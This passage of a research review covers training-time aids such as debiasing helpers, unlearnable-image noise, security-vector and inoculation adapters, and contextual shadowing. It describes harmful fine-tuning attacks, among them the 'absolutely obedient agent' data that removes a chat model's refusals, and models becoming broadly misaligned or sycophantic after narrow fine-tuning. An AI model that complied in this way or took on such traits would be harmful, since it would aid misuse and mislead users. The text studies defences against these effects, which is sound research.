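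Both teams tested their models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch classifiers that rely on shared words. In the experiments by Clark and colleagues, the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, rose from 62.4 to 67.9 per cent on HANS and fell from 84.2 to 83.0 per cent on ordinary pairs. The experiments by He and colleagues measured how well BERT recognised pairs that were *not* entailments, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. On pairs with the same words in a different order, a helper built around word overlap raised BERT's score from 7.8 to 70.9.

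Small errors on the biased examples may not fully explain these gains. He et al. also tried a helper that saw only the second sentence of each pair, so it couldn't have known how many words the two had in common. With this helper, BERT scored even higher on the reordered pairs, at 79.8. The overlap helper led to clearly better scores on two other kinds of pair in HANS (41.2 against 23.7, and 61.0 against 40.8). Clark et al. noticed that BERT's results on HANS varied a lot between training runs, and they got slightly higher accuracy (69.2 per cent) by simply giving less weight to examples that were easy for the helper.

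A helper can also block useful learning. He et al. tested a helper that received the words of both sentences but not their order, and the accuracy of a simple classifier on ordinary pairs fell from 72.2 to 56.3 per cent. Words are evidence about meaning as well as a source of bias, and training put little pressure on the classifier to learn what the helper already supplied. In the extreme case, where a superficial cue predicts every answer in the training set, the helper makes no errors and the main model learns nothing.

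#### Compensating for the helper

Clark and colleagues found a less obvious problem using an artificial bias. They added a token to the start of the second sentence that usually indicated the answer, and another to the end that showed whether the first was reliable or random. The helper received only the first token, so its predictions were confident even when that token was random. The main model received both, and when the second marked the first as random, it learned to subtract the helper's prediction from its own. It still did this after the researchers removed the helper, giving the answer suggested by the first token a probability of 22.5 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for an unbiased model.

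The product formula is exact only if the biased features and the rest of the input are independent given the answer, and the second token broke that assumption. A language model could similarly compensate for a training-time aid that is too strong on only some prompts.

Clark and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the main model set the helper's weight for each example. On the artificial data, this raised the 22.5 per cent to 34.5. But the main model could also reduce the helper's weight to nearly zero and learn the bias itself. This sometimes happened, so they added a penalty to discourage it. On a set of questions about pictures in which the common answers differ between training and testing, the plain product barely raised accuracy, from 39.2 to 39.9 per cent. The adjustable weight raised it to 48.7, and adding the penalty raised it to 52.1. The last figure is probably somewhat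 too high, because the team used the test set to choose the strength of the penalty.

#### What the main model still represents

A main model that no longer gives biased answers may still have learned to detect the bias. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's activations whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The probe was right 88.8 per cent of the time when BERT had been trained in the ordinary way, and 91 to 92 per cent when it had been trained with versions of the product method. A second measure, of how easily the probe could extract the information, also went up. Other debiasing methods produced larger increases, and the models least affected by the bias generally encoded it most clearly.

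This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the helper leaves the main model with nothing to learn about the bias. One possible reason is that a model has to recognise shared words to treat those pairs more carefully. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model's answers on HANS suggest it was using that information differently.

### Images with nothing to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people post photographs online without helping companies to train image classifiers on them. Their method adds faint noise to each image so that the training loss is already low. They argued that this would trick a network into finding "nothing" to learn. The noise comes from the following objective:

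$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ a network with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ the noise. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the noise too faint for people to notice. Researchers call this a min-min objective because it minimises the same loss over both the weights and the noise. Huang and colleagues trained a network for a few steps, adjusted the noise to lower the loss further, and repeated this until the network made few errors. They then discarded that network and trained new ones on the noisy images.

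On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a network called ResNet-18 normally classified 94.8 per cent of clean test images correctly. After training on noisy images, its accuracy was 19.9 per cent, or 16.4 per cent when every image in a class carried the same noise. Guessing would give 10 per cent. When only 80 per cent of the training images had noise, accuracy was about 87 per cent, but most of that came from the clean images, since a network trained on the clean 20 per cent alone reached 84 per cent.

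However, the new networks started with random weights, so at first they gave every class a probability of roughly 10 per cent and made large errors on the noisy images too. The noise had made the errors small only for the network that Huang and colleagues trained alongside it, so the new networks had to learn something before their errors could fall.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that the models learned the noise. Even when each image had its own noise pattern, a linear model trained on the noise alone predicted the labels of its training patterns with 100 per cent accuracy. The same kind of model reached only 49.9 per cent on the clean images. The noise was therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training, is very easy to learn, and is missing from ordinary images.

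Yu and colleagues then made artificial noise by drawing random patterns clustered by class, without using a network or minimising a loss. This noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.5 per cent, compared with the 19.9 per cent they measured with the noise from Huang and colleagues. Noise that another group had optimised to *maximise* a trained network's error reduced accuracy further, to 6.3 per cent. So a low initial loss does not explain why these images are hard to learn from.

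The Rescorla–Wagner rule describes this situation quite well. If two cues start from zero and always appear together, they share the prediction in proportion to their learning rates. The noise is like a cue with a very high learning rate, so it accounts for most of the prediction and leaves little error from which to learn about the picture. The networks' errors are small later in training only because they learned the shortcut first.

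#### Useful features learned anyway

Low test accuracy also doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing about the images. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on several kinds of noisy data and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned nothing useful, accuracy should have been no better than the 36.0 per cent reached with random, untrained layers.

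| Noise in the CIFAR-10 training images | Test accuracy after ordinary training (%) | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, separate noise for each image | 24.6 | 39.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, same noise for each class | 14.5 | 34.1 |
| Noise that maximises a trained network's error | 8.0 | 70.0 |
| Repeating mathematical patterns (autoregressive noise) | 13.8 | 58.7 |
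| Random noise, same for each class | 10.0 | 66.8 |

Several networks had learned a good deal even though they seemed to have learned nothing. The noise from Huang and colleagues held up much better, with a gain of less than four points in one form and a small loss in the other. But the pictures under that noise were still learnable. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a linear model to find the noise shared within each class and removed it, a new network reached 90.0 per cent. They also showed that a shortcut doesn't have to be linear, since a linear model couldn't separate the autoregressive noise well.

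Later work partly supports the original explanation. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found that networks trained on the noisy images changed their weights more slowly and by smaller amounts than networks trained on clean ones. But the protection hardly carried over to other tasks, because a shortcut to one kind of label is little help in predicting another. On a dataset labelled for several tasks, for instance, networks could still learn from the noisy images to divide a scene into regions.

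The most relevant result for fine-tuning is that the noise gives much less protection against a pretrained network. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the noise from Huang and colleagues. It reached 61.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.4 per cent for a network trained from scratch, and its weights changed about as much as they did on clean data. It already had useful features for recognising objects, so the noise was no longer so much easier to learn than the pictures. Li and colleagues restored the protection with noise optimised to pull images towards wrong labels, which lowered accuracy to 14.4 per cent.

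An aid that a language model must first learn to use could fail in the same way. Zhou and colleagues borrowed the min-min objective, but this failure is less of a concern for their removable adapter because they train it beforehand.

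## A removable adapter that already performs the behaviour

A removable adapter comes closest to the situation the gradient argument describes. An instruction works only if the model follows it, but developers can train an adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour until the model and adapter together predict them well. Two groups have studied this design. The first reported almost perfect protection, but its experiments left out the hardest part of the problem. The second, about two and a half years later, included that part and found that protection usually also kept the model from learning some of what it was supposed to learn.

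### Security vectors

Zhou and colleagues called their LoRA adapters "security vectors", although they have little to do with steering vectors. The team was thinking of companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, some of which may be harmful.

They started with a collection of about 39,000 harmful questions, written by people, and answers from various language models. They picked the 100 most harmful pairs and trained an adapter on them for 30 passes, keeping the weights of the main model fixed. The main model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They then refined the adapter with the min-min objective from the work on unlearnable images:

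$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\min_{\theta_s} L\big(f(X;\theta,\theta_s),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's own weights, $\theta_s$ is the adapter's weights, and $(X,Y)$ is a harmful question and its answer. The adapter is trained for several steps for each training step on the model's weights. This is meant to keep the adapter working while the model's weights change, as they will during fine-tuning.

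The team then fine-tuned the model's own weights with the frozen adapter attached, removed the adapter, and asked the model to follow three sets of harmful instructions. GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, the average harmfulness rate was 55 per cent. With the adapter attached during fine-tuning, it was 0 per cent. The average score was 1.06 with the adapter and 4.09 without it, compared with 1.02 before any fine-tuning. None of the 1,000 examples were among the 100 used for the adapter. The team trained the protected models for more passes than the unprotected ones to give them enough opportunity to learn.

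The team also used a set of ten examples with no harmful content, which teach the model that it is "AOA", an absolutely obedient agent. These did even more damage to the unprotected model, raising its harmfulness rate to 60 per cent. With the adapter, the rate was again 0. When asked how to start shoplifting, the protected model called itself AOA but refused, so it had learned the new name without becoming obedient.

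This result is harder to explain than the first. An adapter trained on harmful answers should make harmful answers predictable, but it's not obvious why it would also make a promise to obey predictable. Zhou and colleagues call the result surprising.

To check that the model could still learn other things, the team wrote profiles of 100 invented people and trained it to give their details in a fixed format. The protected model got 100 per cent of these answers exactly right, even with 1,000 harmful examples mixed in. The test reused the training questions, so it shows that the model could memorise facts and a format, but not that it could learn a skill and apply it elsewhere.

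Scores on school mathematics problems fell as the number of harmful examples grew, with or without the adapter. The original model solved 22.2 per cent. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, the model trained without the adapter solved 19.6 per cent and the one trained with it solved 20.5 per cent. The differences are small, but the same decline appeared when the harmful examples were mixed with the profiles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model either learned something unforeseen from the harmful data or trained for too long. In either case, its weights changed enough to affect an unrelated ability, which would be surprising if the adapter had left it with almost nothing to learn.

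### Why small gradients may not be the reason

Zhou and colleagues attribute their results to small gradients, but small gradients alone may not explain them. They fine-tuned the model with Adafactor, an optimiser that, like Adam, enlarges small gradients. This rescaling undoes most of the protection when the adapter reduces nearly all the errors together, as it should have done in the runs on harmful data alone. The harmfulness rate in those runs was still zero.

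The content of the remaining errors may matter more. Suppose the adapter makes the model almost certain to answer a harmful question instead of refusing. Most of the remaining error then concerns the wording and details of particular answers. Enlarging the gradients from this error would teach the model those details, and might make it worse at mathematics, without teaching it to comply.

Another possibility is that the model does learn something harmful, but in a form that is useless without the adapter. Consider one layer of the network, with weights $W$. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the activations that reach this layer when the adapter is attached, and $x$ the activations that reach it on the same prompt when the adapter is gone. If $\delta$ is the error signal at the layer's output, a step of plain gradient descent on one token changes the weights by

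$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \delta\, \tilde{x}^\top$$

After the adapter is removed, this update changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta W\, x = -\eta\, \delta\, (\tilde{x}\cdot x)$$

If the adapter has changed the activations a lot, $\tilde{x}\cdot x$ may be small, and the update then has little effect on the model once the adapter is removed. This dot product is the similarity term from the analysis of how learning one example changes another, and a small value can protect the model even if the error is large. Riché and colleagues propose something similar for their own adapters, where any remaining learning of the unwanted trait builds on the adapter and becomes obsolete when developers remove it.

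*Panacea* (2025), which describes a later defence against harmful fine-tuning, also emphasises removing the security vector. It treats the removal as a perturbation that raises the model's loss on harmful data. The method in *Panacea* chooses a perturbation to raise that loss as much as possible, whereas the security-vector objective does not guarantee a large rise. On this view, the model could learn from the harmful data during fine-tuning and lose most of what it learned when the vector is removed.

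We can't tell from the experiments which of these explanations is right, because Zhou and colleagues measured the models' behaviour but not how their gradients or weights changed.

### Protection that depends on the learning rate

Zhou and colleagues found a setting in which the adapter worked less well. They had trained it at a learning rate of 0.001, and it still protected the model when they fine-tuned at most other rates. At 0.005, the protected model became more harmful, though still much less so than the unprotected one. A new adapter, trained at 0.005, restored the protection. They attribute the first adapter's weaker protection to larger changes in the model's weights than it was trained for. They ran these tests on only 20 harmful prompts.

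Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested security vectors independently in *Representation Noising*, as a comparison for their own defence. They used the same model but different harmful data, and fine-tuned with Adam. A classifier gave each answer a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. Before fine-tuning, the average score was 0.05.

| Learning rate | Harmful examples | Score without the adapter | Score with the adapter |
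|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 0.00003 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.00006 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.00006 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

These learning rates are not directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues because the optimisers differ. At the lowest rate, the adapter worked about as well as in the original study, but at the highest rate, with 10,000 examples, it made little difference. In a second test, on 351 examples of toxic text, the model trained with the adapter had a toxicity score of 0.16 at the lowest rate and about 0.35 at the other two. The unprotected model scored between 0.40 and 0.74.

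The test was easy for the adapter in one way, since Rosati and colleagues trained it on the same harmful examples they later used for fine-tuning. But they trained it for only one pass and left out the min-min step because the original paper didn't describe it in enough detail. A full version might have done better at the higher rates.

The results in the table suggest that the adapter doesn't just slow learning by a constant factor. In the one-weight model, the outcome depended on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. By that measure, 10,000 examples at the lowest rate is nearly four times as much training as 1,000 at the highest. The unprotected model scored 0.74 in both cases. The model with the adapter scored 0.08 after the longer run at the low rate and 0.52 after the shorter run at the high rate.

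So the size of each step seems to matter more than the total amount of training. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' explanation that a frozen adapter produces the unwanted behaviour only in combination with weights similar to those it was trained with. If large steps move the model's weights too far from those, the adapter stops working properly, the errors grow, and the model starts to learn the behaviour in the ordinary way. The min-min step should help prevent this, which makes its absence from the second study more important.

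### Wanted and unwanted traits in the same answers

Setting the learning rate to zero would also have given a harmfulness rate of 0 per cent in the runs on harmful data alone. Only the runs with the invented profiles show that the adapter did more than block all learning. In those runs, the harmful and useful content were in separate examples on unrelated topics. Real training data often combine the two, as in the programs that teach a model both to code and to cut corners.

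Riché and colleagues built their experiments around this problem. In each of their nine setups, the training answers show both a trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. A method does well only if the model learns the first and not the second.

Riché and colleagues also chose pairs of traits that both carry over to new prompts. Researchers studying emergent misalignment might instead aim to teach the narrow behaviour in the data, such as giving bad medical advice, and prevent the broad misalignment that follows. Any method that stops a model from generalising would then look successful, even though developers usually want what a model learns to generalise.

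| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Emergent misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
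| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B (base model) | Writing in capitals | Flattery |

The experiment with French and dangerous sports advice illustrates the procedure. The team took 5,000 general conversations and had another model rewrite the answers to be grossly misaligned. They trained an "inoculation adapter" on these, froze it, and attached a second, untrained adapter for the task. They trained the task adapter on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They then discarded the inoculation adapter and checked whether the model answered in French, and whether it gave misaligned answers to 48 questions unrelated to the training topic.

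Apart from the refinement step, this is nearly the same method as security vectors. The main difference is that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model's own weights, which stay fixed here.

#### Does the adapter have to carry the trait?

Zhou and colleagues did not report a test with an adapter unrelated to harmful behaviour. Such a test would be useful because any frozen adapter changes the model's activations, and a model trained with the adapter in place may behave differently when it is removed.

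Riché and colleagues ran two controls. A random adapter, scaled to the same size as the real one, gave about the same results as no adapter. The second control was an adapter trained on an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals when the unwanted trait was misalignment. This adapter reduced the unwanted trait in several setups, but clearly less than the right adapter did. It also reduced the wanted trait. The team thinks the model may have learned both traits partly in a form that depended on the irrelevant adapter being there.

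So most of the protection comes from the adapter's content, as the original claim requires. Starting loss was also lower with the adapter attached in most of the nine setups, which fits that claim. But the result with the irrelevant adapter shows that an aid can partly suppress a trait without predicting it.

The adapter can work even if its training data doesn't closely match the fine-tuning data. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 examples for their adapter and the 1,000 for fine-tuning from the same collection, but Riché and colleagues always used different sources for the two adapters. In six setups, Riché and colleagues also trained an adapter on the same questions as the task data, with answers rewritten to show only the unwanted trait. This adapter did not work significantly better.

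### The cost to the wanted trait

On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than any other method in the comparison, but it preserved less of the wanted trait than prompts or preventative steering did. In the comments on *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, the team's summary post, a team member attributes this loss to the model learning the wanted trait conditional on the unwanted one.

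For example, the task adapter learns to answer in French while the model around it is behaving maliciously. Some of what it learns may depend on activations that occur only in that state, and so may be lost when the state ends. In the formula for $\Delta W\,x$, a small $\tilde{x}\cdot x$ weakens everything the model learned from those prompts, including the French. An adapter that protected the model only by making the unwanted trait predictable wouldn't have this side effect.

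The team tried to reduce the loss by letting the model turn the inoculation adapter down where it wasn't needed. A LoRA adapter takes the activations $x$ at some point in the network, compresses them into a short list of numbers with a matrix $A$, expands the list again with a matrix $B$, and adds the result, $BAx$, to the network's normal calculation. In the *gated* variant, each number in the short list is first multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1:

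$$B\big(g(x)\odot Ax\big), \qquad g(x) = \sigma(W_g x + b_g)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists number by number. The inoculation adapter's $A$ and $B$ stay frozen, but $W_g$ and $b_g$ are trained along with the task adapter, at 30 times its learning rate, so that the gates adjust first. All the gates start half open.

The *complementary-gated* variant also applies the opposite factor to the task adapter:

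$$B_{\text{inoc}}\big(g(x)\odot A_{\text{inoc}}x\big) + B_{\text{task}}\big((1-g(x))\odot A_{\text{task}}x\big)$$

The task adapter is weak where the inoculation adapter is strong, so it has less influence on the output there and receives smaller gradients. Developers discard the gates along with the inoculation adapter, which leaves the task adapter at full strength everywhere. That may be one reason this variant preserves wanted traits well.

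Clark and colleagues found that the main model could turn down their adjustable helper and then learn the bias itself. The gates seem to carry a milder form of this risk. With one set of gates, the model kept about as much of the wanted trait as it did under preventative steering and showed less of the unwanted one. With complementary gates, it kept about as much of the wanted trait as a model trained with no protection, but the unwanted trait was suppressed only about as much as under steering. The gated variants also left more hidden triggers than the plain adapter.

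One reader of the post suggested a different remedy: letting the inoculation adapter keep learning at a low rate so that it could adjust to changes in the rest of the model. The min-min step in security vectors has a similar purpose. The team member recalled trying this in one setup, where it improved suppression very little and significantly weakened the wanted trait. An adapter that keeps learning can also absorb the wanted trait, which is then lost when developers remove the adapter.

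### Nine setups, five methods

Besides inoculation prompting and preventative steering, the comparison included two methods that don't supply the unwanted trait at all.

Concept ablation fine-tuning is nearly the opposite of a training-time aid. Developers find the directions in the activations that represent the unwanted trait, and remove them during training:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, and the columns of $Q$ are the directions to remove. The model has to learn the task without using those directions. After training, developers stop removing them.

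KL regularisation adds a penalty to the loss for changing the model's predictions on neutral text:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the predictions of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The term penalises good and bad changes alike.

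To average over such different traits, Riché and colleagues put every result on a common scale, where 0 is the trait's level before fine-tuning. For the unwanted trait, 1 is the level after fine-tuning with no protection. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level after training on clean data that show only that trait. They limited scores to the range from 0 to 1 so that one extreme result couldn't dominate the average.

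KL regularisation did worst overall, as one would expect when both traits carry over to new prompts. Concept ablation offered a worse compromise between the two traits, on average, than either prompts or steering. For each of the other methods, at least one of the three kinds of inoculation adapter offered a better compromise. So in these experiments, supplying the unwanted trait worked better than removing it from the activations or discouraging change in general. However, the team adapted concept ablation for the comparison, using the inoculation adapter to help find the directions and a language model to choose among them, so a more careful version might do better.

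It is very uncertain how much the adapters improve on prompts or steering. Results varied a lot between setups, and with only nine setups, the confidence intervals for the averages are wide. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* says that it can't confidently conclude how large the improvement is. In the four setups that involve emergent misalignment, the intervals for each setup are probably too narrow, because they treat 480 answers to 48 questions as independent.

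The team designed three of the nine setups to be difficult for prompts, which favours the adapters. But its choice of which runs to report favours the other methods. In the four misalignment setups, it reported the best of three prompts and the best of three steering vectors derived from them. In every setup, it reported the best of three penalty strengths for KL regularisation. For the plain inoculation adapter, it reported the first version it trained.

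In the one setup that combined French with dangerous sports advice, the plain and gated adapters both reduced misalignment more than the best prompt, and the model spoke French about as often as with the prompt. The complementary-gated adapter did about as well as the prompt. The reduction in the wanted trait is therefore an average, and a developer can't yet predict how large it will be for a particular task or which variant will suit that task.

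### Traits that no prompt can elicit

If an aid protects a model by making the unwanted trait predictable, a prompt that fails to elicit the trait should give little protection, and an adapter that elicits it should give more. The three setups designed to be difficult for prompts test this prediction. In each, the team first checked that the prompt elicited the trait only weakly.

The first of these setups uses a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word forward by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, the third by 9 and so on, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". The team trained Llama-3.1-70B, which can't write in this cipher even when given the rule, on 50,000 French answers, all enciphered. The wanted trait was speaking French, with or without the cipher, and the unwanted trait was using the cipher for coherent answers.

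Without protection, the model began to learn enciphered French, though not very well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the deciphered text was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and a little over 0.20 after 50,000. A prompt that explained the cipher didn't prevent this. With any of the three inoculation adapters, the model learned to speak French and did not reliably learn the cipher, even though its training data contained no ordinary French.

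This is one of the clearest results in favour of the original claim. The inoculation adapter had learned the cipher from about 48,000 other answers. With it attached, the model already tended to encipher its answers, so the main thing left to learn was to answer in French. Llama-3.1-70B could already write French, so the task adapter only had to make it the default. When the team removed the inoculation adapter, the model kept its French but lost most of the cipher. The result is limited because even the unprotected model used the cipher poorly, so there was little new ability to prevent.

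The second setup used Qwen2.5-7B, which refuses requests to write hate speech, and training answers that contained hate speech in capitals. All three adapters suppressed the hate speech, which the prompt had failed to do.

The third setup used a base model, Gemma-2-27B, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Telling such a model that it is "a sycophantic assistant" has little effect. An adapter trained directly on flattering answers would have taught it both to follow instructions and to flatter, and would have supplied both during fine-tuning. To separate the two, the team first trained a temporary adapter for following instructions and kept it attached while they trained the flattery adapter. The three inoculation adapters were the only methods that reduced flattery, but none of them removed it.

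Preventative steering did well in two of these three setups, even though the prompts used to make its vectors were themselves among the weakest methods there. This counts somewhat against the simple prediction. Developers usually make a steering vector by comparing the model's activations under prompts that bring out the trait with its activations under prompts that suppress it. In these setups, almost no pairs of answers differed enough to pass the normal filter, so the team kept the pairs with the largest difference, however small. A prompt too weak to make a model show a trait can evidently still shift its activations in a useful direction, and developers can then add that shift at a much greater strength than the prompt produced.

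## Facts that the training text has already stated

Researchers who want a language model to remember new facts sometimes find that it doesn't, because the training text made those facts too easy to predict. Their experiments are a useful independent check on the gradient argument because they aren't trying to protect the model from anything. Facts are also easier to score than traits such as malice, since an answer is usually right or wrong.

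### Contextual shadowing

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) introduces 75 items of invented news about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events. Each item comes with five multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can use the news, not just repeat it. For instance, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

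The team used six versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models with at least 3 billion parameters answered well with the news in the prompt, but poorly without it after fine-tuning on plain statements of the news. Fine-tuning worked much better on questions and answers that each model had written itself with the news in its prompt. The models trained on these questions and answers alone, using 1,024 conversations for each news item. In mathematics and coding, the larger models then came close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt.

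The team then preceded each question with a short exchange in which the assistant stated the news. The questions and answers were the same as before, but learning almost disappeared. This happened at every model size, although the smallest models had often gained nothing from fine-tuning even without the added exchange. It also happened when the training text consisted of paraphrases or implications of the news. Park and colleagues call the effect contextual shadowing. They reported the best of 11 checkpoints from each run, so stopping training at a bad moment can't explain it.

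In their interpretation, the model can work out the answer from the news, so the answer is "no surprise" and teaches it little. The experiment fits the gradient argument unusually well. The model had written its answers with the news in its context, so training on them with the news put back was nearly the same as training a model on its own output, where the expected gradient starts at zero.

The model also trained on the assistant's statement of the news, because the loss covered everything the assistant wrote. But training on plain statements had already proved a poor way to teach the news.

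Contextual shadowing could affect ordinary training too. A textbook usually defines a term before using it, so a model trained on the whole book may learn less from the later uses than if it trained on them separately.

### Help that is sometimes missing

Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) appear to have found the opposite in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*. In context-enhanced learning, developers place helpful text before a training example but compute no loss on that text. In their experiments, this let a model learn a task from about a tenth as many examples.

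The task was an artificial kind of translation in which a string of characters went through five steps. Each step moved the first character to the end of the string, then used a phrasebook to replace each pair of characters with another pair. Every character in the final string depended on ten characters in the original. The model received only the original and final strings, so the phrasebooks were very hard to work out. The helpful text listed the phrasebook rules that the example needed.

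Llama 3.2-3B could not at first use a list of phrasebook rules in its prompt. The team trained it on one example from each of at least 300,000 sets of random phrasebooks, so that it learned to apply whatever rules were in the prompt without memorising them. They then trained it on a different, fixed set of phrasebooks and tested it with no rules in the prompt.

| Rules in the training prompts | Result without rules in the prompt |
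|---|---|
| None | Needs about ten times as many examples as with the two partial lists below |
| Needed rules, with a random 20 per cent left out | Learns the translation |
| Needed rules and some others, with the share left out rising from 0 to 100 per cent | Learns fastest |
| All needed rules, every time | Does not learn |
| Incorrect rules, gradually left out | Does not learn |
| Correct rules, gradually left out, for a model that can't yet use them | Does not learn |

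Contextual shadowing also occurred in a different task when the model always had every rule it needed. There was no loss on the rules, so the effect doesn't require a loss on the helpful text. The two studies agree that a model learns little that lasts when it can already use the help and always has it. If the help is sometimes missing, the model makes errors and learns from them.

Leaving out 20 per cent of the rules was enough because each example needed many of them. A string of 20 to 40 characters involves 10 to 20 pairs at each of the five steps, so most examples needed at least one rule that had been left out.

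#### Why partial help speeds up learning

Zhu and colleagues explain the faster learning with a simplified model. At step $i$, it computes

$$V_{i+1} = \mathrm{HardMax}(C_i + W_i)\,\mathrm{Shift}(V_i)$$

Here $V_i$ represents the string, $C_i$ is a table of the rules in the prompt, and $W_i$ is a table of trainable weights. Shift moves the characters, and HardMax selects the replacement with the highest total score for each pair. The sum $C_i + W_i$ plays the same role as $w + a$ in the one-weight model of an aid, so the weights don't need to encode a rule that the prompt already supplies.

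If only one rule is missing, any error in the final string must come from its absence, so the gradient points clearly towards it. If many rules are missing, the error could come from any of them, and in simulations the gradient identified the correct rule less often as the team removed more rules. The team also proved that, in this simplified setting, the number of examples needed without help grows exponentially with the number of steps. With help, it grows only slightly faster than linearly, but that proof uses a search procedure. For gradient descent, they proved a comparable result only for two steps.

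If an aid meant to prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait accounts for nearly all of that trait, it makes the remaining part easier to learn, because the error from that part is no longer mixed with errors about everything else. Inoculation prompting could have this problem if the instruction describes the trait incompletely.

The training prompts also included some rules that no training example needed. The model later did no better than chance on strings that required those rules. Having the rules in the prompt was not enough for the model to learn them, since the loss never depended on them.

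### Similar examples and repeated passages

Most training text doesn't state the answer outright but may contain something close to it. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to translate from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German, with solved examples in the training prompts. Models trained with the examples most similar to the sentence being translated usually did worse than the others when later prompts contained no similar example. They also copied more from the examples in the prompt, even when the translations in those examples didn't match their sources.

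This effect was weaker than contextual shadowing, as expected from the gradient argument. A similar sentence contains only part of the answer, and each training prompt had between zero and five examples, so the model sometimes had to translate without help. Similar examples did not cause this harm in a separate task, writing database queries. The team attributes this to a small pool of examples, which often contained nothing close to the target.

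Models trained with random examples had the opposite problem, learning the task but gradually losing the ability to benefit from a similar example. A mixture of similar and random examples largely avoided both problems.

A repeated passage is an extreme case of a training example that resembles an earlier one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, used an autonomous AI research system to study repetition in a small model that learns by filling in hidden words. They added pairs of passages to its training text. The second passage either copied the first exactly or restated it in other words. The two passages were either in the same window, the stretch of text the model sees at once, or in separate windows.

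They then measured how much a source passage helped the model predict words in a restatement, counting only words that weren't in the source. The table shows the change in this benefit, in nats, relative to a model trained without the extra pairs. A fall of one nat means the source's contribution to the probability of the correct word is about 2.7 times smaller. Each cell gives the results of two training runs.

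| Second passage | Same window | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | −0.683, −1.010 | +0.009, −0.134 |
| Restatement | +0.712, +0.824 | +0.116, +0.028 |

Training with an exact copy of a passage in the same window made the model worse at using a source for anything except copying. Putting the copies in separate windows removed most of the harm, even though the model still trained on the same text. The copy probably did harm because the model could fill in a hidden word by finding it there, so it got little practice at using the passage's meaning. Restatements provide that practice, but only if both versions are in the same window.

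This experiment measures how well the model uses a passage in its context, whereas the experiment with invented news measured what it remembered. It still shows that training on easy predictions can teach a model something unwanted. The repeated passages seem to have taught this model to rely on copying, much as networks trained on "unlearnable" images learned to rely on the noise.

### Which requests retrieve a fact

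A model that fails to state a fact may still have learned it. In the translation experiments, for example, the models applied the phrasebook rules almost perfectly but could hardly ever complete a written rule when Zhu and colleagues gave them its first half.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y", using invented countries and capitals. The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5 per cent of the time. It was right only 2.4 per cent of the time when the prompt was "The capital of X:", and never when it was "- Capital of X:". Training for four times as long didn't help with the last prompt.

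The facts were nevertheless in the weights. The team took the activations immediately before the answer, which they call the context state, and replaced those produced by "- Capital of X:" with those produced by "The capital of X is". This raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 per cent.

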